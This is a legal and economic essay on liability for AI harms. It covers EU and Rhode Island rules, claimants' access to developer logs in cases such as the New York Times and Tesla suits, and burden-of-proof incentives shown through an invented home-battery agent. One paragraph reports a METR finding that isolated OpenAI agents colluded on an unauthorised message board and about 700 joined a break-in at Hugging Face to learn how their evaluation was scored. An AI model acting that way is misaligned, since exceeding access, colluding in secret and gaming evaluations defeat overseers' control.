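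### Too weak for claimants

Critics who think the European rules are too weak want the abandoned directive back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist in the European Parliament, called its withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc reported. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that the withdrawal left people struggling to prove fault and causation, according to Soares.

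They are right about the gap, but the withdrawn proposal would have filled only part of it. Claimants would still have had to prove fault in most cases, and the European Parliament's summary described the proposal's presumption of causation as "targeted". The Product Liability Directive is already better for someone physically injured by a chatbot, because it does not require fault and allows disclosure for every kind of AI system. People with purely financial losses or discrimination claims lost the most from the withdrawal.

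Both directives require claimants to show a plausible claim before they get any evidence, which is a problem. The neighbour in the drain case would need a copy of the conversation from the man who mixed the products. If he had deleted it, she might have little more than his recollection. That might be enough, since plausibility is a low standard, but national courts will decide how low.

### Too heavy for developers

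Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, thinks the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules and that more regulation would leave European developers further behind American and Chinese ones. This is a reasonable argument against new compliance duties, but it is less convincing against liability, because the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive apply to anyone who sells in Europe, including American developers.

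In Rhode Island, Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that H 8052 would make developers liable for uses they had no control over. Gilrein (2026) thought the bill would particularly discourage companies from publishing open models, because a developer could be liable for what a stranger later built. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) added that the original developer of a model has "little to no visibility or control" over its use. That is true of published weights, and often of a model inside another company's product, but it poorly describes a company that runs its own chatbot. A bill could meet most of the objection by applying its presumptions only to systems the developer still controls, as Article 11 does for later defects.

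Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored an earlier version, said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms" (What's Up Newp, 2025). It covers a broader list of wrongs than that suggests, but the sponsors were right that ordinary negligence law has no clear answer when a model does something harmful that neither its user nor its developer intended.

Developers also fear paying for harm they did not cause. The presumptions carry less of this risk than a full reversal, because a claimant has to meet conditions first. If 30 of 100 claimants deserve to win but none can prove it, the ordinary rule leads to 30 mistakes and a full reversal leads to 70. If 25 of the deserving claimants and 15 of the others can meet the conditions for a presumption, and the developer can rebut none of them, the court makes 20 mistakes, fewer than under either other rule. But if looser conditions let 45 of the undeserving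 claimants qualify instead of 15, the court would make 50 mistakes, more than under the ordinary rule. Whether the presumptions reduce mistakes therefore depends on how strictly judges read words such as "likely" and "excessive", which the directive does not define.

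## Whether claimants can obtain the logs without a change in the burden

Presumptions are harder to justify if claimants can already get the developer's records. In an American federal court, discovery covers any unprivileged document relevant to the dispute and proportionate to its needs. Confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer are usually privileged. State courts have broadly similar rules. Supporters of the ordinary burdens of proof rely on discovery, so their position depends on how well it works against companies that run AI systems.

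### How companies resist disclosure

Cen and colleagues examined 13 cases or groups of cases in which people challenged automated systems. They started from cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then found more by following citations to and from those cases and using AI-assisted search tools. They included older disputes over software that scored teachers, predicted reoffending or accused people of benefit fraud, because few suits over recent AI models have reached a final judgment.

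The study's method would probably miss companies that hand over their records without objecting, because court files contain little evidence of such disclosures. The study is therefore good evidence of how companies resist disclosure, but not of how often they succeed.

Only one of the 13 is a negligence or product liability suit over a death. It concerns Nylah Anderson, who died aged ten in December 2021 after attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had allegedly recommended to her. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, the federal shield for online services. An appeal court revived it in August 2024, but it still had not reached discovery when Cen and colleagues described it in 2026. The Section 230 defence had delayed by years any argument over which records TikTok should produce.

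The table gives the main arguments that companies and public bodies used to resist disclosure.

| Argument against disclosure | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the system is enough | Houston's school district, over software that scored teachers | The court disagreed, because teachers could not check their own scores |
| The developer's own tests are enough | Prosecutors, over DNA-matching software | A California court accepted this in 2015; a New Jersey court rejected it in 2021 |
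| People made the decision, not the software | The insurer UnitedHealth, over a tool that predicted how much care patients needed | The judge refused to limit discovery to that question at first |
| The information is a trade secret | Meta, over the mix of data used to train its Llama models | Meta did not produce the mix |
| Disclosure would invade users' privacy | OpenAI, over ChatGPT conversations | The court ordered production without users' identities |
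| Production would be too burdensome | Meta, over raw data it had collected for fine-tuning | The court refused access to the raw data but ordered production of some finished datasets |
| The records no longer exist | Canada's immigration department, which deleted officers' spreadsheets daily | The court doubted that this was best practice but ordered nothing |

An AI developer could adapt UnitedHealth's argument by saying that its model only gave advice and the user decided what to do. UnitedHealth wanted discovery limited at first to whether its tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, with the rest to follow only if those patients' claims survived. The judge thought this would "create more problems than it would solve". A developer that won such an order could delay disclosing how its filter worked, which a claimant needs to know to prove breach.

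### The circular demand

A claimant often has to explain why he needs a record before he can see it. The company replies that he has not shown the record would help, which he can't do without reading it. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" and argue that it gives private parties control over proof.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a claimant can get past this problem and how it can return. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and alleges that it screened him out because of his race, age and disability. He had no internal documents when he sued, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and the judge found it plausible that software had made the decision.

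The suit went ahead, and Mobley's lawyers asked for the data that Workday had used to check the tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to the company's own fact sheet, which described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. When the lawyers asked for records of how the tool had treated other applicants, Workday said these belonged to the employers that used the tool, and the employers referred the lawyers back to Workday.

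Someone injured by a chatbot may find the first stage easier than Mobley did, because a saved transcript of a dangerous answer is usually enough to make a claim plausible. The circular demand is more likely to cause trouble later, when the claimant wants evidence that the developer should have known about the fault. In the drain case, the man might ask for other users' conversations in which the chatbot recommended the same mixture, but he can't show that any exist until he sees them.

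Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who cannot inspect a model's weights might learn enough by sending the model thousands of questions, if he has the computing power and the right version is still available. Such testing is useful for proving how a system behaves, but less useful for proving what a company's staff knew. It cannot reveal, for example, that an employee read a complaint in March and ignored it. A negligence claimant needs the internal documents for that, and the study finds that companies guard these especially closely because they reveal so much.

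### Refusals in the DNA software cases

TrueAllele is a program that analyses mixed DNA samples and calculates how strongly they point to a particular person. Defendants in criminal trials have sought its source code to check for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. They refused under each of the main tests that states use to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury.

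In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought the defence could learn enough from published studies and descriptions of the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court noted that the developer or law enforcement agencies had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. It ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

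The defence in *Pickett* had an unusual advantage because experts had already examined the code of FST, a program similar to TrueAllele, and found an undisclosed design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The experts had that code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. In all three cases where the defence obtained TrueAllele's code, it could point to errors that outsiders had found in comparable software.

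These refusals apply only partly to a claim for damages. Criminal defendants generally have narrower rights to demand documents than civil claimants. TrueAllele's developer was also not a party to the prosecutions, whereas an AI developer is usually the defendant in a damages claim. Finally, the courts were deciding whether a method was reliable in general, while a claimant injured by a chatbot mostly wants the records of particular conversations and decisions, which are easier to produce and reveal less about how the product works.

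On the other hand, a criminal defendant may go to prison and has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. If judges protect a company's code even then, a claimant seeking money can't assume they will be more generous to him. The figure is best read as a warning to claimants who need to examine the inside of a filter or model, but it is weak evidence about logs. In the UnitedHealth case, the court refused the patients' request for source code, data and rules but granted their other requests.

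### A test for deciding what to disclose

Cen and colleagues propose a test in three steps for judges who have to settle these disputes.

1. The judge compares what each side can see. The request fails if the claimant could already prove his case, or if he could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk it creates for the company. The request passes if this ratio is at least as high as the ratio for a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of his claim.
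3. The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it is equally useful and does not lower the ratio. It may even accept an adverse inference instead of disclosing anything.

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to create the same access for himself. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is. Invented figures for the drain case show how the second step works:

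| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: his own log, and questions to the same model version | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| Filter scores and complaints about the same answer, without names | $300,000 | $25,000 | 12 |
| The model's weights | $2 million | $10 million | 0.2 |

The man would get the scores and complaints but not the weights, which seems right. But a ratio can give odd results. A request with a benefit of $1 million and a risk of $125,000 would fail because its ratio is only 8, even though the benefit exceeds the risk by much more than it does in the baseline.

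The measure of benefit also suits models better than logs, because someone with enough money could train a similar model, but nobody can recreate a reviewer's notes on an account. The first step also brings back some of the circularity that the test is meant to remove, since a judge who has not seen the company's records must guess whether they would prove the claim. The judge could reduce that problem by reading a sample privately before ruling.

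### The crash record in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

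Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee. They also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, alleging that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had not given adequate warnings about it. Their lawyers wanted the data the car had recorded in the moments before the crash, but Tesla said it did not have them.

*The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the claimants' side hired a hacker known as greentheonly to examine the contents of the car's Autopilot computer. He found that within minutes of the crash the car had packaged its data, sent them to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla then located the record on its servers. Its lawyer conceded that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything.

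The data helped both sides. The claimants' experts used it to reconstruct what the car had detected, and found that the car's map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. The data also supported Tesla's argument that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the cruise control.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

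The claimants won under the ordinary burdens of proof. They had to prove that the car was defective and that the defect was a cause of the harm. Tesla had to prove McGee's share of the fault, because a Florida statute requires a defendant that blames someone outside the suit to plead and prove that person's fault. Tesla had little difficulty, since McGee admitted at trial that he had taken his eyes off the road. Neither Benavides nor Angulo was to blame, so there was no negligence on their part for a rule like last clear chance to excuse.

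In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, which would take the case to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. One of Tesla's complaints was that the claimants had prejudiced the jury by suggesting that the company hid data.

*Benavides* supports the view that claimants can win without a presumption, but it also shows how much can depend on luck. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the claimants could contradict Tesla only because the car's computer had survived and still held traces of the upload. A chatbot user's phone, by contrast, may hold the conversation, but it never held the filter's score or the reviewer's note, so the user can't use it to check a developer's statement that those records don't exist.

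### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* suit

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced parts of them. Other newspapers and authors brought similar suits. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often users received copied text.

Cen and colleagues report that nearly a year after suing, the newspapers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving those logs, even though they had asked it to. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. The order did not cover some business customers whose contracts provided that OpenAI would store nothing.

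OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and conflicted with privacy laws around the world. Sam Altman, its chief executive, proposed an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with chatbots much as the law protects those with doctors and lawyers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end the general duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving logs connected with the newspapers' websites.

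The parties then disputed which logs OpenAI should produce. According to National Law Review, the newspapers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the newspapers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work.

In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk when the logs would be anonymous and a protective order would restrict their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She also thought that conversations without copied text could bear on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT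 Logs* (2025) reported that she declined to reconsider in December, because OpenAI had raised no new facts.

OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Stein to overturn Judge Wang's order in a brief that also opposed giving the same logs to the authors suing it. Judge Stein upheld the order in full. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from the period before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

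OpenAI's privacy objection deserved more weight than its defeats in court suggest. Removing account names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has typed in his employer, illness and street. The protective order does more for privacy because it lets only the lawyers and experts in the case read the logs. With that safeguard, the objection is a good reason to restrict how claimants use the logs, but not to withhold them.

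Injury claimants can draw on these orders. A claimant's request for his own conversation raises no privacy problem, and if he also wants other people's, he can now cite a case in which a court ordered the disclosure of millions. If a chatbot gives a particular dangerous answer once in every million conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, which could show that the developer should have noticed the fault. But judges weigh the burden of disclosure against the size of the dispute, and few would order a sample that large for a $100,000 injury.

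### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

Before it sued, British Columbia asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI refused, Weichel reported. "We should all be asking them why," said Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general.

The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, has also struggled to get information from OpenAI. The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported that after the attack the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. The company did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and ordered production in September. OpenAI has asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review that order.

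The claimants in San Francisco had more success obtaining the logs. They had evidently seen the conversations by the time the court ruled on secrecy, since they had proposed redactions. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, adds that the claimants planned to quote the conversations at length in amended complaints. The remaining dispute was over whether the public could read them too.

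On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that OpenAI and Altman could not keep the logs secret as a whole. They had the burden of proof because federal courts presume that the public may read court records, and a party that wants to seal one must overcome that presumption. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright suit in the same district, sets out this rule.

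The Canadian Press reported how Judge Corley dealt with OpenAI's arguments:

- A "blanket" request for secrecy was especially inappropriate because the media had already published much of the material.
- OpenAI cited the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy.
- OpenAI referred only vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law. Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending, and the provincial government opposed sealing.
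- OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

She allowed narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making weapons and explosives. The claimants had also wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. The order set the release for 8 December.

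A government and a regulator asked for the conversations and didn't get them, while people who sued obtained them within about eight months of the first federal suits. This is good evidence that claimants with a serious claim and capable lawyers can get the conversations through discovery. It weakens the argument for presuming what a chatbot wrote, or what a user told it, when the developer still has the transcript.

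But the claimants' main complaint is that OpenAI's managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police, and the conversations cannot prove that. The claimants need the staff's written assessment and the managers' messages. If OpenAI's lawyers took part in the decision, the company may argue that some of those messages are privileged. Workday has claimed privilege to withhold audits of its recruitment software, arguing that its lawyers directed them. Privilege protects legal advice but not the underlying facts, so the claimants could still question the managers under oath about what they knew and when.

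### Records that no longer exist

A court order can't recover a log that the developer has lawfully deleted. OpenAI usually erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. James Gates, the husband in the alleged poisoning case, fell ill months before he found the list with the instruction to clear all conversations. If anyone followed that instruction, the 30 days could have ended before he had any reason to contact OpenAI.

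The preservation order in the *New York Times* suit saved some conversations that OpenAI would otherwise have erased, but any benefit to injury claimants was incidental. The order covered deletions between May and September 2025, so it does not help a claimant whose relative deleted a conversation in 2026.

Sometimes a missing record is itself evidence. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged software that set their care budgets. The state disclosed the software's method, its data and the weight it gave each factor. It had no records of tests for accuracy or bias because it had never run any. A claimant who discovers that an AI company ran no such tests can use that to prove the company took too little care. The claimant would still have to prove causation without the test results that might have shown how often the model failed.

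Companies also overlook records they have. In a copyright suit brought by authors against Meta, a company witness testified that Meta could not find details of what it had downloaded from a library of pirated books, but the logs turned up in April 2025. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned of another internal database only because a document they had received linked to it. The court ordered further searches in November 2025, five months after it had ruled for Meta on the main issue of fair use.

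An adverse inference rarely helps when logs are lost through routine deletion or missed in a careless search, because neither is an attempt to hide evidence. In these situations there is still a case for moving the burden to the developer, even if discovery works well. That case is strongest when the developer should have kept the record and the claimant cannot prove causation without it, but it is weak if the developer deleted the conversation at the user's request.

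### The cost of reading the records

An outsider with access to a developer's records can learn a great deal about what its agents did. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Such evidence would be very useful to a claimant who had to prove what an agent did and in what order.

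But METR's staff study AI agents for a living, and few claimants could assemble such a team. Even having an expert may not be enough. The expert in the Houston teachers' case saw much of the scoring software's source code but still could not reproduce any teacher's score, because each score depended on every other teacher's results. The teachers eventually won a settlement in which the district agreed not to dismiss anyone based on scores that nobody could verify.

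OpenAI let the newspapers suing it search its training data on two computers that it had set up for them. After the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and results from one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer rely on the recovered files. OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine.

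At an assumed $500 an hour, 150 hours of expert work costs $75,000. *The New York Times* can afford that, but the man in the drain case, with a loss of $100,000 and perhaps a 60 per cent chance of winning, could expect to recover only $60,000 on average, less than the expert work would cost. A judge can also make the claimant pay part of the cost of retrieving records, as happened in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment suit in which the claimant sought emails stored on old backup tapes.

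Claimants can each pay less by sharing the cost. If the same $75,000 of work served all 33 suits in the California proceeding that includes *Raine*, each claimant's share would be about $2,300. Sharing works well for questions common to all the suits, such as why OpenAI changed its instructions to the model. Each family would still have to pay for evidence about its own relative's conversations and state of mind.

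People who sue later could save even more by using evidence that earlier claimants found, but protective orders often forbid sharing it outside the case. Judge Corley's ruling matters to later claimants because once the Tumbler Ridge conversations are public, anyone with a similar claim can cite them without paying for discovery. The ruling does not make OpenAI's internal messages public.

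## What each rule pays out and what conduct it rewards

A developer that knows what it will owe after an accident can decide beforehand how closely to watch its systems and which records to keep. Users can decide how attentive to be. An invented case with invented figures shows how the rules affect those decisions.

An AI agent runs the heating and the storage battery in a man's home. One winter evening the battery overheats, and the agent sends two alerts to his phone. He sees them, ignores them and goes to bed. At 11.20 p.m. the developer's monitoring system also flags the overheating. The developer could disconnect the battery remotely but does nothing, and at midnight the battery catches fire. Nobody is hurt, but the fire does $500,000 of damage. A jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the man and 60 per cent on the developer.

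### The awards

| Rule | The user receives |
|---|---|
| Total bar | $0 |
| Total bar, with last clear chance proved | $500,000 |
| Comparative fault | $300,000 |

The last-clear-chance award does not depend on the user's share of the fault. If the jury assigned him 60 per cent instead, he would still receive $500,000 under last clear chance, but $200,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under the modified forms.

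His home insurer would probably pay for the repairs and then sue the developer in his place. His fault would reduce the insurer's claim just as it would reduce his own. But an insurer can afford experts and handles many fire claims, so its claim is less likely to fail for lack of evidence than an injured person's claim for $100,000.

Now suppose the house is in Germany, the damage is €500,000 and the new Product Liability Directive applies. The user would argue that the agent was defective because a system in charge of a battery should disconnect it when it overheats, and would not need to prove carelessness. The developer might answer that the agent did what people could expect by sending two alerts. It could not easily call its remote monitoring a separate service, because the directive's preamble treats a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature as part of the product. A court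 may also presume a defect from an obvious malfunction such as a battery fire.

If the user won, the court could reduce the award for his own fault. A 40 per cent reduction would leave €300,000, the equivalent of the American award under comparative fault. But the reduction is harder to predict, because the court might not have made a finding about the developer's fault to compare with his. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself, so the award might not cover the battery.

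### When the user fails last

Under last clear chance, the user's award depends on the order of events, and tort law treats that order inconsistently. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White 2025) compares seven doctrines about people who do wrong one after another. Both wrongdoers pay under some doctrines, but only one pays under others.

Suppose the user wakes when the fire has done only $50,000 of damage. He could put it out with an extinguisher, but films it for ten minutes instead. Under the traditional doctrine of avoidable consequences, he cannot recover the $450,000 of damage that follows, however careless the developer was. Under last clear chance, he may recover everything if his carelessness came before the developer's.

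The American Law Institute replaced that doctrine with comparative fault in its volume on apportionment, but in 2022 its members voted 36 to 33 against doing the same in a newer volume on remedies. Abraham and White found no persuasive reason for the differences between the doctrines.

Courts also disagree when the order of events is the same. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) describes a Canadian case in which one driver negligently left his truck on a highway and another ran into it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance. In Lithuania, a car hit a combine harvester that its driver had left unlit in the road, and the court held the harvester's driver solely liable.

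Having the last chance to prevent the harm is therefore a weak reason in itself for making the developer pay all the damages. A better reason would be that the rule leads people to behave more safely.

### Whether users grow careless

Suppose a fault like this one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500,000 fire, so the expected loss is $5,000. The user can remove the danger for $100 by switching off the battery and having it checked. If he doesn't, the developer can remove it for $400, which includes staff time and the cost of leaving the house cold. It is cheapest for the user to act, but if he doesn't, the developer should.

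Under last clear chance, a developer that ignored the flag would expect to pay $5,000, so it spends the $400 to act on it. A user who knows this can ignore the alert and save $100. Comparative fault has the same weakness. The developer would still expect to pay $3,000 if it did nothing, so it acts and prevents the fire, and the user never has to pay his 40 per cent share of the loss.

Under the total bar, the developer owes nothing and has no financial reason to act. The user faces the whole $5,000 loss, so he deals with the alert. *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1982) gives a general version of this result, in which liability rules lead both people to act optimally if the second does so only when the first has. Shavell also found that this may not hold in an extension of his model. The battery case shows the danger of relying on the user's incentive, because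 if he forgets, the developer lets the house burn.

The economist Donald Wittman proposed a solution in 1981 that he called marginal cost liability. As Visscher explains it, a careless first person must pay the extra cost that his carelessness imposes on the second, as well as any loss that still occurs. A second person who fails to take the extra precaution pays for the loss instead. The battery user would owe the developer $400 for dealing with the fault, so he would rather spend $100 himself.

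| Rule | What the developer does after an ignored alert | What a calculating user does | Total cost if the user calculates | Total cost if the user forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bar | Nothing | Deals with the alert | $100 | $5,000 |
| Last clear chance | Disconnects the battery | Ignores the alert | $400 | $400 |
| Comparative fault, 40/60 | Disconnects the battery | Ignores the alert | $400 | $400 |
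| Marginal cost liability | Disconnects the battery | Deals with the alert | $100 | $400 |

On these figures, the total bar costs less than last clear chance only if fewer than about 6 per cent of users forget. Common experience with silenced smoke alarms suggests that the real proportion is higher.

Wittman's solution, marginal cost liability, costs least whatever the proportion, but a court cannot easily apply it. Tort law deals with losses that have occurred, so it does not cover a case where the developer acts quickly and prevents the loss. Wittman relied partly on fines, such as those for traffic offences, to charge people for the precautions they force on others. No such fine exists for ignoring a battery alert, though a developer could put a call-out charge in its contract. Wittman also thought comparative fault could not give both people enough reason to take care. Visscher considers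 comparative fault the second-best choice where marginal cost liability is impractical.

Comparative fault can also leave the developer with too little reason to act. If disconnecting the battery cost $4,000, it would be worth doing to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. But a developer that expected to pay only 60 per cent of that loss, or $3,000, would save money by leaving the battery on. Under last clear chance, the developer would disconnect it because it would expect to pay the full $5,000 otherwise.

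Visscher concludes that making injurers compensate for their victims' carelessness leads victims to take too little care and injurers to take too much. But he assumes that money can fully make up for the loss, and a man asleep above a burning battery may die. Most users also don't know the law or whether the developer will act in time. The argument is most plausible for small property losses and for repeated alerts that people already find annoying. It is very weak in the case of a suicidal teenager, and it does not apply to a neighbour who never received an alert.

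### When the verdict depends on the logs

So far the jury has known how careless the developer was. Now suppose it can find out only from the developer's logs. Half the time the logs would show that the developer was at fault, for example because an employee saw the flag and ignored it. The other half they would clear the developer, perhaps because it sent a command to disconnect and the battery did not respond. The user can prove everything else.

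If the logs are available, the developer has an even chance of owing $300,000 under comparative fault, so its expected cost is $150,000. If they are not, the party with the burden of proof loses. The table also includes a state that applies the total bar and last clear chance, assuming that the same logs would decide both whether the developer was negligent and whether it had the last opportunity to avoid the harm.

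| Rule | Developer keeps the logs | No logs, claimant bears the burden | No logs, developer bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | $150,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Last clear chance | $250,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

Under comparative fault, the developer saves $150,000 for each such fire by having no logs if the claimant bears the burden of proof, and by keeping logs if the developer bears it. The burden therefore puts the cost of missing records on whoever bears it.

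Whether the developer keeps logs also affects how carefully it runs its system. With logs, it owes $300,000 after a fire only if it was careless. Without logs, it owes the same amount after a given fire whether or not it was careful, whoever bears the burden of proof. A developer that bears the burden still gains by having fewer fires, much as it would under strict liability, but if the plaintiff bears it, the developer can never lose and liability gives it no reason to prevent fires. Moving the burden to the developer therefore does the most good if it leads developers to keep logs.

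These results assume that the developer faces no penalty for having no logs and that the user has no other evidence. After a serious fire, the developer should expect a lawsuit and would have to preserve any logs it had, so it really makes the choice beforehand, when it decides what to record and how soon to delete it. If readings on the user's phone let him prove the developer's fault in a third of cases, having no logs would cost the developer $100,000 when the user bears the burden of proof, which is still less than keeping them would cost.

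The assumption of an even chance matters little here. If the logs would incriminate the developer only 10 per cent of the time, keeping them would cost it $30,000 on average, while having none would cost it nothing if the claimant bears the burden. If they would incriminate it 90 per cent of the time, keeping them would cost $270,000 on average, which is less than the $300,000 it would owe without them if it bears the burden. In this simple model, then, the ordinary burden discourages developers from keeping logs and a full reversal encourages them to, whether the developer is good or bad.

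If a weaker presumption let claimants win half the cases in which the developer had no logs, a developer without logs would pay an average of $150,000 per case. Developers that expected their logs to clear them more than half the time would keep the logs, and the others would not.

The model leaves out the logs' other uses. Engineers need them to find faults, and a company that cannot explain a fire may lose customers. Those benefits could easily outweigh $150,000 for a rare fire. But a damaging log can harm the company more than the award does, because other claimants can use it and newspapers can print it. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies that found that the threat of reputational harm from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they may have to pay.

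### Who can prove it more cheaply

Economists have also asked who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence exists. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, look for the rule that costs least to run. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, the party that bears it presents evidence only if the evidence is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. The claimant should therefore bear the burden if

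*probability of fault × claimant's cost of proving it < probability of no fault × defendant's cost of disproving it.*

Suppose the developer could find and explain its logs for $10,000, while the user would spend $75,000 on lawyers and experts to do the same. If there is an even chance that the developer was at fault, the expected cost is $37,500 when the user bears the burden of proof and $5,000 when the developer does. With these figures, the user should bear the burden only if the chance that the developer was at fault is below about 12 per cent.

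Hay and Spier nonetheless defend the ordinary rule for most cases. In their illustration, 90 per cent of people obey the law and the claimant's costs are 50 per cent higher than the defendant's. On those assumptions, the burden should shift to the defendant only if the known facts, such as the type of accident, are more than six times as likely after carelessness as after care. They also point out that a defendant with the burden will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence. In the battery case, that could encourage weak claims that settle for less than $10,000.

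Their model supports leaving the burden of proving the user's fault on the developer, at least if the court considers the developer's fault first. Once the court knows that the developer was careless, it is less likely that the user was too, because one person's carelessness is often enough to explain an accident. The argument is weaker if the court considers both parties' fault together, as it might in the battery case, where the same log might show the alerts and the developer's response to the flag.

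Hay and Spier assume that both sides can get the evidence and already know what it contains. If so, and if the law requires an efficient amount of care, moving the burden of proof does not change how careful people are. Neither part of the assumption fits a claimant who has never seen the developer's logs, and nobody can present a log that no longer exists. Their model is therefore a good argument for making a developer with logs produce them first, but it doesn't settle what a court should do when the logs are missing.

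*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico 2008) starts from conduct instead of legal costs and concludes that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the first party the strongest incentive to behave well. The battery figures show one way this can happen. If the developer bears the burden, a careful developer spends $10,000 proving its care and a careless one pays $300,000, so being careful saves $290,000. If the user bears the burden and can prove his case, a careful developer spends nothing, so being careful saves the full $300,000. But this advantage disappears if the user cannot get the evidence, because the careless developer then pays nothing either.

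In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the law professor Louis Kaplow argues that when courts decide how strong the evidence must be, they should weigh how far liability would deter harmful conduct against how far it would discourage useful conduct. He compares this to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The doctor should consider how likely the illness is, how much treatment would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one.

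Kaplow's approach would justify asking for less proof when a developer could have prevented a house fire with a cheap automatic switch, because few useful products would disappear. It would justify asking for more when liability might lead developers to stop their systems from answering medical questions. The approach is attractive for legislators writing a presumption for one kind of product. A trial judge would have much more trouble applying it, because a verdict's effect on a whole industry is harder to estimate than the cause of one fire.

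### The incentive not to look

A developer can avoid creating damaging logs by not investigating. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages companies from testing for risks and disclosing what they find. A test that reveals a danger can help a claimant prove that the product caused his injury. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. Other manufacturers face similar pressures, but regulators often require them to test their products and report the results.

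Statutes in California and New York require large AI developers to adopt safety protocols, but only for catastrophic risks. They would not require a company to investigate whether its home agent occasionally overheats a battery.

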